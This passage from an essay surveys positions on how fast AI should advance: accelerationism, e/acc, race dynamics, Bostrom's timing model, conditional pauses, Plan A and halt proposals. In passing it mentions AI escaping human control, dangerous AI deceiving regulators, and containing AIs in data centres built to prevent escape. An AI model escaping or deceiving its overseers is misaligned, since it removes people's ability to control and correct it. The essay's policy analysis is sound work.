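The replacement argument led to a longer exchange with a commenter called Denkenberger, who argued that a future run by AI would almost certainly differ in value from one run by humans, and that over billions of years even a tiny difference would be enormous. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone one, in which case the gain would be some extra centuries of human control, a very short time on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger replied that this works only if humans are certain to lose control eventually. If preventing a takeover now left even a 1% chance of lasting human control, a hundredth of 10²³ lives, or 10²¹, would still be at stake. Barnett's position then depends on refusing to multiply enormous values by speculative probabilities, which many people who aren't accelerationists would also refuse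 to do.

Barnett's calculation still has to include the death of everyone now alive, since that would be a short-term effect. He agrees, and he sides with acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. In another forum post, he calls acceleration morally acceptable if it comes with adequate safety measures. Someone who put the risk at 20% and thought a five-year pause would halve it could accept everything he says about prediction and still want the pause. About 300 million people would die during those five years, but reducing the risk by ten percentage points would save an expected 800 million.

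Barnett expects little from delay because aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through wide use, as people noticed what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, and cites recent models' growing reliability at doing what users want.

A commenter, titotal, agreed that societies learn to adapt to a technology as it arrives, but drew the opposite conclusion about speed, because adapting is harder when change is very quick. An airline that introduces one new aircraft every ten years can learn from each crash before the next design flies, which would be impossible if it introduced one every month. Learning from use is therefore a good argument against a long halt, but it supports a moderate pace at least as well as a faster one. The commenter also asked Barnett how fast he thought AI should advance, since "accelerationist" implies that the present speed is too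 low.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level of capability. An accelerationist might answer that AI will also do safety research, and do it faster as models improve. That could offset the lost time for technical work, but it would help less with passing laws or investigating accidents, which still take months or years of human effort.

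### Effective accelerationism

Unlike the arguments so far, which value AGI for what it would do for people, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, values technological growth for its own sake. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. The user was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs the computing company Extropic. He was still defending e/acc in 2026, in a debate with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises Verdon's side as pushing progress as quickly as possible. Buterin wants to accelerate more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

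*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) draws on the physicist Jeremy England's work to argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy. Living things, for example, take in energy, use it to maintain and copy themselves, and give off heat. Intelligence helps organisms find energy, and markets do the same for civilisations, so Jezos and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. They conclude that people should follow "the will of the universe" and help civilisation grow. Since e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", a future that belonged to machines could count as a success. Rosa, who wants AGI for the sake of her patients, would probably be horrified by that outcome.

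Critics mostly attack the step from what the universe favours to what people ought to do. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body should feed new life. Her body might indeed feed new life, but that is no reason to let her die. Thermodynamics is also a poor guide to speed, because it can show which way a process will tend to go but not how quickly. Even a process that everyone wants can go too fast, as when fuel explodes instead of burning.

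A defender can make the economic argument without the cosmic one. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that governments try to control a chaotic system with models that are far too simple, and that free competition is a better way to discover what a new technology is good for. They cite the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, rules that make every company behave alike would slow the discovery of better methods.

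The argument from variety is the most persuasive part of e/acc, and it doesn't depend on anything having a will. Its weakness is that selection works by letting failures die out while the rest carry on. Competitors can learn from one company's failed chatbot, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone. The argument is therefore a good reason to leave ordinary AI products alone, but a bad reason to allow experiments that could end the selection process itself.

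People who would welcome a future of machines may still care whether the machines are conscious. Beff Jezos and bayeslord see no need to worry about unconscious superintelligence, because they expect conscious systems to outcompete it. This is a guess about evolution, and e/acc gives no reason to wait and test it. The two writers set e/acc against the effective altruists who oppose building AGI, though some commentators think the two camps have similar views.

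### The race with a rival country

The race argument appeals to governments because it doesn't require them to be optimistic about AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to speed up one's own AI development and reach AGI before others do. They find four assumptions behind it:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world.
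3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

The second assumption is close to what other authors call the dominance doctrine. In 2024 an official American commission on relations with China advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also counted Altman and Amodei among the supporters of racing. Garekar reported that by September 2026 the leaders of both their companies supported a coordinated slowdown. Like Viktor, they could keep their views on China and still accept a slowdown that also bound their rivals.

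The argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the outcomes illustrative values and then revise them twice. The table shows the values for one country.

| Outcome | According to supporters of racing | After counting the risks of a race | After also doubting the winner's advantage |
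|---|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the payoffs that supporters assign, racing is better whether the rival races (2 against 0) or holds back (4 against 3). The first revision lowers the payoff when both sides race, because racing makes catastrophes more likely. AI could escape human control, or a small group could use it to seize power. A country that believed its rival was about to gain world domination might also start a war to prevent it. This last danger follows from the race argument's second assumption, because a country would go to war over such an advantage only if it believed the advantage was real.

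The second revision lowers the value of winning. Dominance may require a very large lead, and a large lead is hard to keep. A rival can steal the finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' computer security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that could not steal the model might sabotage the data centre or bomb it.

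The revised table still does not make holding back the better choice. If the rival's behaviour is fixed, racing gives the same result as holding back (3 against 3) or a better one (1 against 0), so a cautious minister who saw any chance of the rival racing would still race. The reply therefore depends on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's.

Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of racing if this country races. On the supporters' values, racing is then worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. Holding back is worth 3 multiplied by the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above 73%. On the fully revised values, racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and a chance above 40% is enough. The numbers are only illustrative, but with the two revisions, a country needs much less influence over its rival for restraint to be worthwhile.

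It is hard to judge whether the United States has that influence over China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no real race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved between countries. They cited a study that found no public evidence that China was racing to AGI, and warned that the United States could cause a race by trying to win one. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reports that when American companies proposed to slow down in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic". China's distrust of the proposal makes an agreement look harder to reach, but it doesn't prove that China is racing.

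A race between companies can also continue when none of them expects to benefit from AGI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that choose between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company's haste is therefore weak evidence that its leaders believe in accelerationism.

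Supporters of racing can still ask what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic, and they recommend agreements with inspections and penalties to prevent it. On the values in the table, the country should race, but this depends on the assumption that being dominated is worse than a mutual race. If a mutual race would probably end in extinction, it could be the worst outcome, and a country might do better to let its rival race alone.

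## Variabilists: the case for a speed that depends on stage and conditions

Variabilists think the right speed for AI development depends on the stage of development, the kind of technology, or what tests and incidents show, and many combine these criteria. A variabilist might want to hurry until AGI exists and then wait before using it widely. Another might want to hurry with vaccines but hold back AI that can improve itself. A third might want to continue until a test or an accident shows that a system is dangerous.

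A single point on a scale from slow to fast can't represent a rule that varies speed by stage and conditions, even if the point marks the average speed. Suppose someone wants five years of rapid progress followed by a five-year standstill. Ten years at half speed might produce the same AI by the end, but researchers wouldn't get what the standstill was meant to give them, which is five years to study the most capable systems before the next ones arrive.

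### Hurrying first and waiting later

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains the most detailed argument for varying speed by stage. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist and so excludes the future generations that dominated his earlier *Astronomical Waste*. He also sets aside what he calls arcane matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

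Bostrom begins by comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. Even if superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, a risk of up to a third would be worth taking (1 − 40/60).

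The choice is rarely between now and never, however. Safety researchers could use a delay to make the launch less dangerous, while people would go on dying of other causes. Bostrom's model includes both effects, and the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

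Suppose the risk today is 50%, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 2.7. The best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting that long gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

Waiting stops saving lives on balance when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%, because one more year would lower that risk by only about two percentage points. About 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the extra year would lose about as many lives as it saved.

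The best wait depends heavily on how quickly safety improves, as the formula shows when applied to other rates:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk today is 50% | Risk at launch in that case | Best wait if the risk today is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.3 years |

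Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. At 1% a year, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and at 90% a year researchers soon finish most of the work.

So far the model assumes that safety improves at a constant rate and that superintelligence is ready to launch. Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases, before and after AGI becomes available. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors in the first phase, but in the second they can examine the system itself and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects the second phase to begin with a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, followed by about a year of fairly rapid progress and then diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios the best pause after AGI becomes available is between a few months and a few years.

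In several scenarios, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than we would on the present course, because the productive period then begins while more people are alive to benefit. A year of delay adds much more safety after AGI exists than before, so Bostrom advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A sick 80-year-old has more reason than a healthy teenager to want AGI soon, because the teenager will probably survive a ten-year wait and the 80-year-old may not. Better medicine would make waiting less risky for both. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, they could wait 50 years for AGI with no more risk of dying first than they now face in under ten.

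### Objections to the model

Readers mostly objected to the moral assumption that only existing people matter. One argued that it settles the answer before any calculation begins, since it allows the present generation to risk the whole human future for its own survival. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this view as a complete morality, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. He had also written papers that gave future generations full weight, an approach he thought was even further from how governments make decisions. The critic answered that governments can care less about future people than about present ones without being indifferent to extinction.

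The critic is right about that, and even a small concern for future people changes the result a lot. Another reader reran the model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the case above, that sacrifice would allow a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Bostrom did consider people's concern for their families. An old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thought the two effects roughly cancelled out. This doesn't answer the critics, because she may also want her grandchildren to have descendants.

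Another complaint is about the model's use of averages. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than 40. Many people who would accept a shared gamble would be appalled by that trade, but a calculation of average life expectancy doesn't distinguish between the two.

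Other readers thought Bostrom had left out important possibilities. Doctors might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, or to preserve the brains of the dying for later revival. He agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but noted that longevity research had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. Some readers feared a future worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's model doesn't include such an outcome. Adding one would make a failed launch worse and lengthen the optimal wait.

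In the worked case, raising the assumed length of life after the launch from 1,400 years to a million shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A longer life after the launch makes it more important to live until the launch, but also more important for the launch to succeed. A commenter who called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary was wrong to claim that choosing a million would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases.

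### Defensive technology first

A variabilist may also want different technologies to develop at different speeds at the same time. Vitalik Buterin, who debated the founder of e/acc in 2026, proposed a version of this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and differential development.

Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect others than to attack them. Vaccines and cleaner indoor air defend against pandemics, secure software defends against hackers, and tools that let readers add corrections to misleading posts defend against propaganda. He argues that people who can defend themselves have less need for a powerful central authority to keep them safe. d/acc therefore responds to two fears, that dangerous technology will escape control and that a government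 or company will use the danger as a reason to control everyone.

The order in which technologies arrive matters because many AI abilities help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems and a criminal break into them. If the hospital gets the model six months before the criminal does, everyone may be safer. An engineered virus is harder to defend against, because it may take weeks to create but years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

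The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal in 2026 for AI that automates AI research. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Above a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, protection against attacks, or useful applications such as AlphaFold. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so IFP argues that this pacing need not slow innovation overall.

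Critics of d/acc can question whether defensive technology can be separated from offensive technology. A system able to design any vaccine may need the knowledge to design a virus, a problem similar to Barnett's doubt that limited tools can deliver AGI's benefits. Defensive technology also offers more protection against people with dangerous tools than against a superintelligence that could outthink the defenders. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered stronger measures for that case. He favoured making people legally liable for harm done by AI. If that proved insufficient, he favoured giving the world a way to pause when the danger became serious, by cutting its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

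### Pauses that begin on a condition

*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause the relevant work if one of them gets a bad enough result. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that AGI companies should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That phrase probably made agreement easier, because each expert could imagine a different level of danger.

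Bostrom adds tests to one version of his timing model. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass three independent tests less than 1% of the time (0.2³), but one with a 20% risk would pass them 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Tests like these would catch a very dangerous system, but they could hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In this version, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue safety work if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

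Pauses differ in what starts and ends them. In 2023 Scott Alexander summarised a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* sorts their proposals into five kinds:

- In a simple pause, companies stop for a fixed period, such as the six months that the Future of Life Institute requested that year.
- A surgical pause begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leading developers can afford to wait.
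- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency to check new models, as medicines regulators check drugs.
- A total stop has no planned end, because its supporters expect dangerous AI to deceive any regulator or to be too risky even to test.
- The remaining option is no pause, for people who think that a pause would do more harm than good.

Surgical and regulatory pauses are the clearest variabilist proposals on this list. A simple pause starts and ends on set dates, whatever anyone learns in the meantime. Many participants had signed the institute's letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple pause. Companies might have spent the six months preparing their next models anyway, and would have had more powerful chips to train them on when the pause ended.

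The surgical pause is meant to fix this through careful timing. Alexander argues that if Western companies are about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, they should pause for 1.9999 years. That would give safety researchers as much time as possible with the most advanced models without letting China catch up. But nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how far behind the rival is. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is now only a few months ahead, which wouldn't leave much time for a pause.

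The outcome of a regulatory pause depends more on how regulators behave than on timing. Alexander expects them to be too cautious, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. An AI agency with the same habits could make the pause nearly permanent. Alexander thinks this might be acceptable to people who fear extinction, but not to people who mainly fear spam.

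Nora Belrose, who debated against pausing, expected the least careful researchers to move to countries without a pause or to work for secret laboratories. She also thought companies would find loopholes in any definition of a "frontier" model, and that the decision about when to lift the pause would become a political fight with little connection to safety research. A pause could then leave AI development to less careful people even if most companies obeyed it.

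### Anthropic's option and Plan A

By 2026, AI companies themselves were discussing a pause. In June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on the possibility that AI would soon take over AI research. Its central recommendation, quoted in Olle Häggström's *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026), is that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and safety research can catch up. Anthropic asked only for the ability to pause, though newspapers around the world reported that it wanted a pause as soon as possible. It refused to pause alone, arguing that less careful competitors would overtake it.

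The following month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described how it thought governments should use such an option. *AI 2040*, its year-by-year scenario, also known as Plan A, has superintelligence arriving in 2040. The authors think it would otherwise arrive in about 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* that the change would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

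The plan starts with a deal between the United States and China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The plan's authors think the countries could find 98.5% of those existing chips. The countries move the chips into data centres that inspectors from both sides can audit. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models at a brisk pace, under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time.

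In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the limit, at about the level of the greatest human geniuses. Over the next several years, huge numbers of AIs at that level work on making AI reliably safe, inside data centres built to keep them from escaping. Around 2040 in the scenario, once people are very sure this work has succeeded, they give the AIs some powers, such as control over nuclear weapons, and go on to superintelligence. If the AIs advise waiting until 2100, Alexander thinks people should wait.

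Plan A thus moves from restriction to rapid growth, then to a pause, and then to a launch that depends on evidence. Its authors also give reasons for not going much more slowly:

- Treaties tend to break down. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.
- A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might be able to build a dangerous AI with them in a little over a decade.
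- As chips and methods improve, a small laboratory will eventually be able to do what now takes an enormous data centre, and inspectors can't watch every small laboratory.

Even the slow parts of the plan would seem very fast to most people. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Alexander claims that this "slow" world would move faster than the fast one accelerationists imagine, and would cure cancer by 2035.

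Some of the plan's critics wanted tighter limits. One commenter on the announcement argued that controlling giant data centres wouldn't be enough, because a researcher might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The commenter wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though he was open to harsher restrictions if there was enough political support. He also said a longer shutdown, which the authors call Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

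### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers warn that companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They also warn that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", including the technology and institutions needed, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

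The letter had 1,224 signatures within a day or so, and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In one early count, though, only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

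Readers can infer little from a signature about how fast the signer wants AI to develop. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, and the one he has in mind would be temporary and would still leave AI progressing much faster than it does today. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign the letter because it concerns the ability to slow down and leaves open when to use it.

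The letter had opponents on both sides. Some feared that international control of AI would lead to tyranny, and others dismissed the letter as a way for the companies to protect their profits. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi observes that many opponents who want AI to go "fast" expect less progress than the signers do. In the same piece, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicts that fully automated research could produce, every 24 hours, an improvement that used to take three to six months. If companies slowed that to one such improvement a month, AI would still advance at least three times as fast as before. Opponents who expect nothing like the acceleration Hammond predicts see less need to slow down.

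Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the letter far too mild. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control, and he compared the signers to engineers who keep a bridge open while disagreeing about whether its chance of collapse is nearer 10% or 90%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further, saying that nobody at a leading laboratory should now be working to make AI more capable. He thought that if one company stopped, the rest could follow more easily, so a company needn't wait for an agreement.

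In September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws backed the letter's idea. In a statement released by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development among themselves. They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Can anyone check the condition?

The main objection to variabilism is that a condition achieves nothing if nobody can check whether companies have met it or force them to. Development would continue as before, and a variabilist who asked for caution would get much the same result as an accelerationist.

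The companies' record on their own promises supports the objection. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reminding them that each had once promised to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment in February. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" of any AI with "critical" capabilities until it had strong safeguards. Soon after the letter, Zvi reported that OpenAI had declared its Astra model critical, locked it down and taken extra precautions, but had no interest in a long pause and still planned to release the model soon. OpenAI could argue that these precautions were the safeguards it had promised. Because OpenAI itself judged both the danger and the adequacy of the safeguards, outsiders had no good way to tell whether it had kept its promise.

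Even an honest developer might not know when to stop. Häggström argues that nobody can identify the last moment at which AI development could still be halted, so people will stop either too early or too late. He prefers too early, and concludes that they should stop as soon as possible. This is a strong argument against a surgical pause, which has to begin close to that moment. It is a weaker argument against Plan A, which pauses at human-genius level and so leaves a margin before superintelligence. However, that margin helps only if inspectors can measure how capable a model is.

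Outsiders can check some conditions much more easily than others. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Plan A's authors suggest four rules that the United States could impose on its own companies, each with outside auditors or other checks:

- Companies would temporarily stop improving their models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
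- Companies could use AI to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- Companies would have to keep the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month, as estimated by independent experts.

Auditors can measure computing power and check when a model finished training, so they could enforce the second and third rules without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But computing power and training dates are only loosely related to danger. The authors admit that fixed shares of computing power would gain most of their extra time while models were still fairly weak, when it is least useful. They think the risk limit would be best if governments could implement it well, but it relies on expert judgement, and companies would press the experts for low estimates.

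A monthly limit also allows the total risk to grow as the transition takes longer. In the example of a 1% limit, if three companies each stayed at the limit, the total risk would be about 42% over 18 months (1 − 0.99⁵⁴) and about 80% over three times as long (1 − 0.99¹⁶²). A rule meant to encourage caution would then make a slow transition more dangerous than a quick one. Governments could avoid this by also limiting the total risk, so that a company that took longer would have to be safer each month.

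Enforcing any of these rules would be difficult at present. The authors believe that the US government could order its companies to pace development today, with almost no preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no American statute explicitly mentions limits on training or computing power, and that courts might not let a president stretch older laws to cover them. Checking whether another country is complying is harder still. Alexander estimates that the data-centre monitoring equipment Plan A requires would take one or two years to get ready. IFP wants the government to support prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre.

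The objection is therefore largely correct about international conditions in 2026, and "Pacing the Frontier" itself says that the world lacks the tools. Someone who supports only the option to pause accepts, for now, that companies will continue at their present speed. But unlike an accelerationist, this person wants governments to build the tools, which could make a condition enforceable within a few years.

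The effect of an unclear condition also depends on the default. Suppose regulators can't tell whether a new model has a 1% or a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company goes ahead if the rule is to continue unless someone proves the model dangerous, but waits, perhaps for decades, if the rule is to stop until someone proves it safe. Bostrom worries about the second outcome, in which people agree that the launch should happen one day but keep postponing it. Two variabilists who agree on every test and threshold could still end up far apart, one close to the accelerationists and the other close to the halt advocates, because they disagree about what to do when the results are unclear.

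## Eventualists and halt advocates: later, not until it is safe, or never

A variabilist who wants development to stop until someone proves a system safe may end up supporting the same law as a halt advocate. Halt advocates agree that the stop should begin now but disagree about how it should end. Many of them are also eventualists. Between them, the two groups hold roughly four views of the long run:

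- Some would build it in a few decades. They want scientists and governments to have time to prepare, and they may accept slow progress in the meantime.
- Some would stop until the world meets certain conditions, such as agreement among scientists that the technology is safe.
- Some would stop with no end in sight. They set no date or test and leave the choice to later generations.
- Some would never build it, whatever researchers learned about its safety.

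People can move between these views without changing what they demand today. Ingrid, the invented computer scientist who wants development stopped until there is evidence that AGI is safe, might conclude after forty years of failed research that the evidence will never come. She would then want the same permanent ban as Owen, the carpenter who never wanted AGI, but for a different reason.

### The argument from the size of the future

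The best-known argument for waiting starts from how many people could live in the future. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposes that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, which looks like a case for hurrying.

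Bostrom argues that the risk of never settling other galaxies matters far more than a delay in settling them. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades, so a delay would waste a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This is roughly consistent with a billion-year future, 1% of which is 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a 30-year wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than about three in 100 million.

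The argument assumes that possible future people count as much as people alive today, so that failing to create a happy person is a loss. It also requires lives in the distant future to count nearly as much as lives now. Bostrom says that discounting later lives slightly would not change his conclusion, but the rate must be extremely low. If people discount the future by 1% a year and start with an 80% chance of survival, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about 15 months.

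In the same paper, Bostrom accepts that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to weigh safety against speed, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. He adopted that narrower view in his later model of the best launch date, where the wait was usually a few years at most. Barnett has a different reason for rejecting the long-term argument. He argues that nobody can predict effects so far ahead.

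To be worthwhile, waiting must also reduce the total risk, including dangers unrelated to AI. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation during the wait, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. If such dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a 30-year wait would add about three percentage points of risk, so it would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that.

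The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If people need superintelligence to settle other stars, a civilisation that never builds it loses almost as much as one that dies out. A supporter of a permanent ban can reply that people might reach the stars without superintelligence, or that it would not be a tragedy if other galaxies stayed empty.

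### What the halt campaigns ask for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction, whoever built it. Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter requesting a six-month pause, writing in TIME that it was "asking for too little". He and Soares also reject building superintelligence through a single international project. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, they argue that cooperation wouldn't make it safe, just as working together wouldn't let alchemists turn lead into gold.

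But they don't want the ban to last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say researchers would eventually find cheaper ways to build AI, or someone would get round the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of competence forever would require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. Even if it didn't, they would oppose it, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. They would use the time to try to make people more intelligent, as MIRI hopes will happen, and they expect this to take decades. They set no date for the ban to end.

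MIRI's technical governance team has turned the demand into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times as many. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

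The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end after years of successful research on alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They would also want strong controls against misuse, a single globally monitored project to continue development, and agreement among experts that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that is "not lifted before" there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry,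 according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

These words could lead one government to lift the ban in five years, when 70% of scientists agree, and another to insist on 95% and keep it for a century. "Not lifted before" also sets only a minimum, so Owen could sign and still hope that the ban would continue after both conditions were met. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, also signed. In a comment quoted by The Decoder, however, he said this was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A signature therefore doesn't show whether someone eventually wants superintelligence.

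Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would close off AGI as well. Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. He would block superintelligence with hard limits on computing power, initially 10²⁷ operations in total for everything that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second while the model runs. The per-second limit is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

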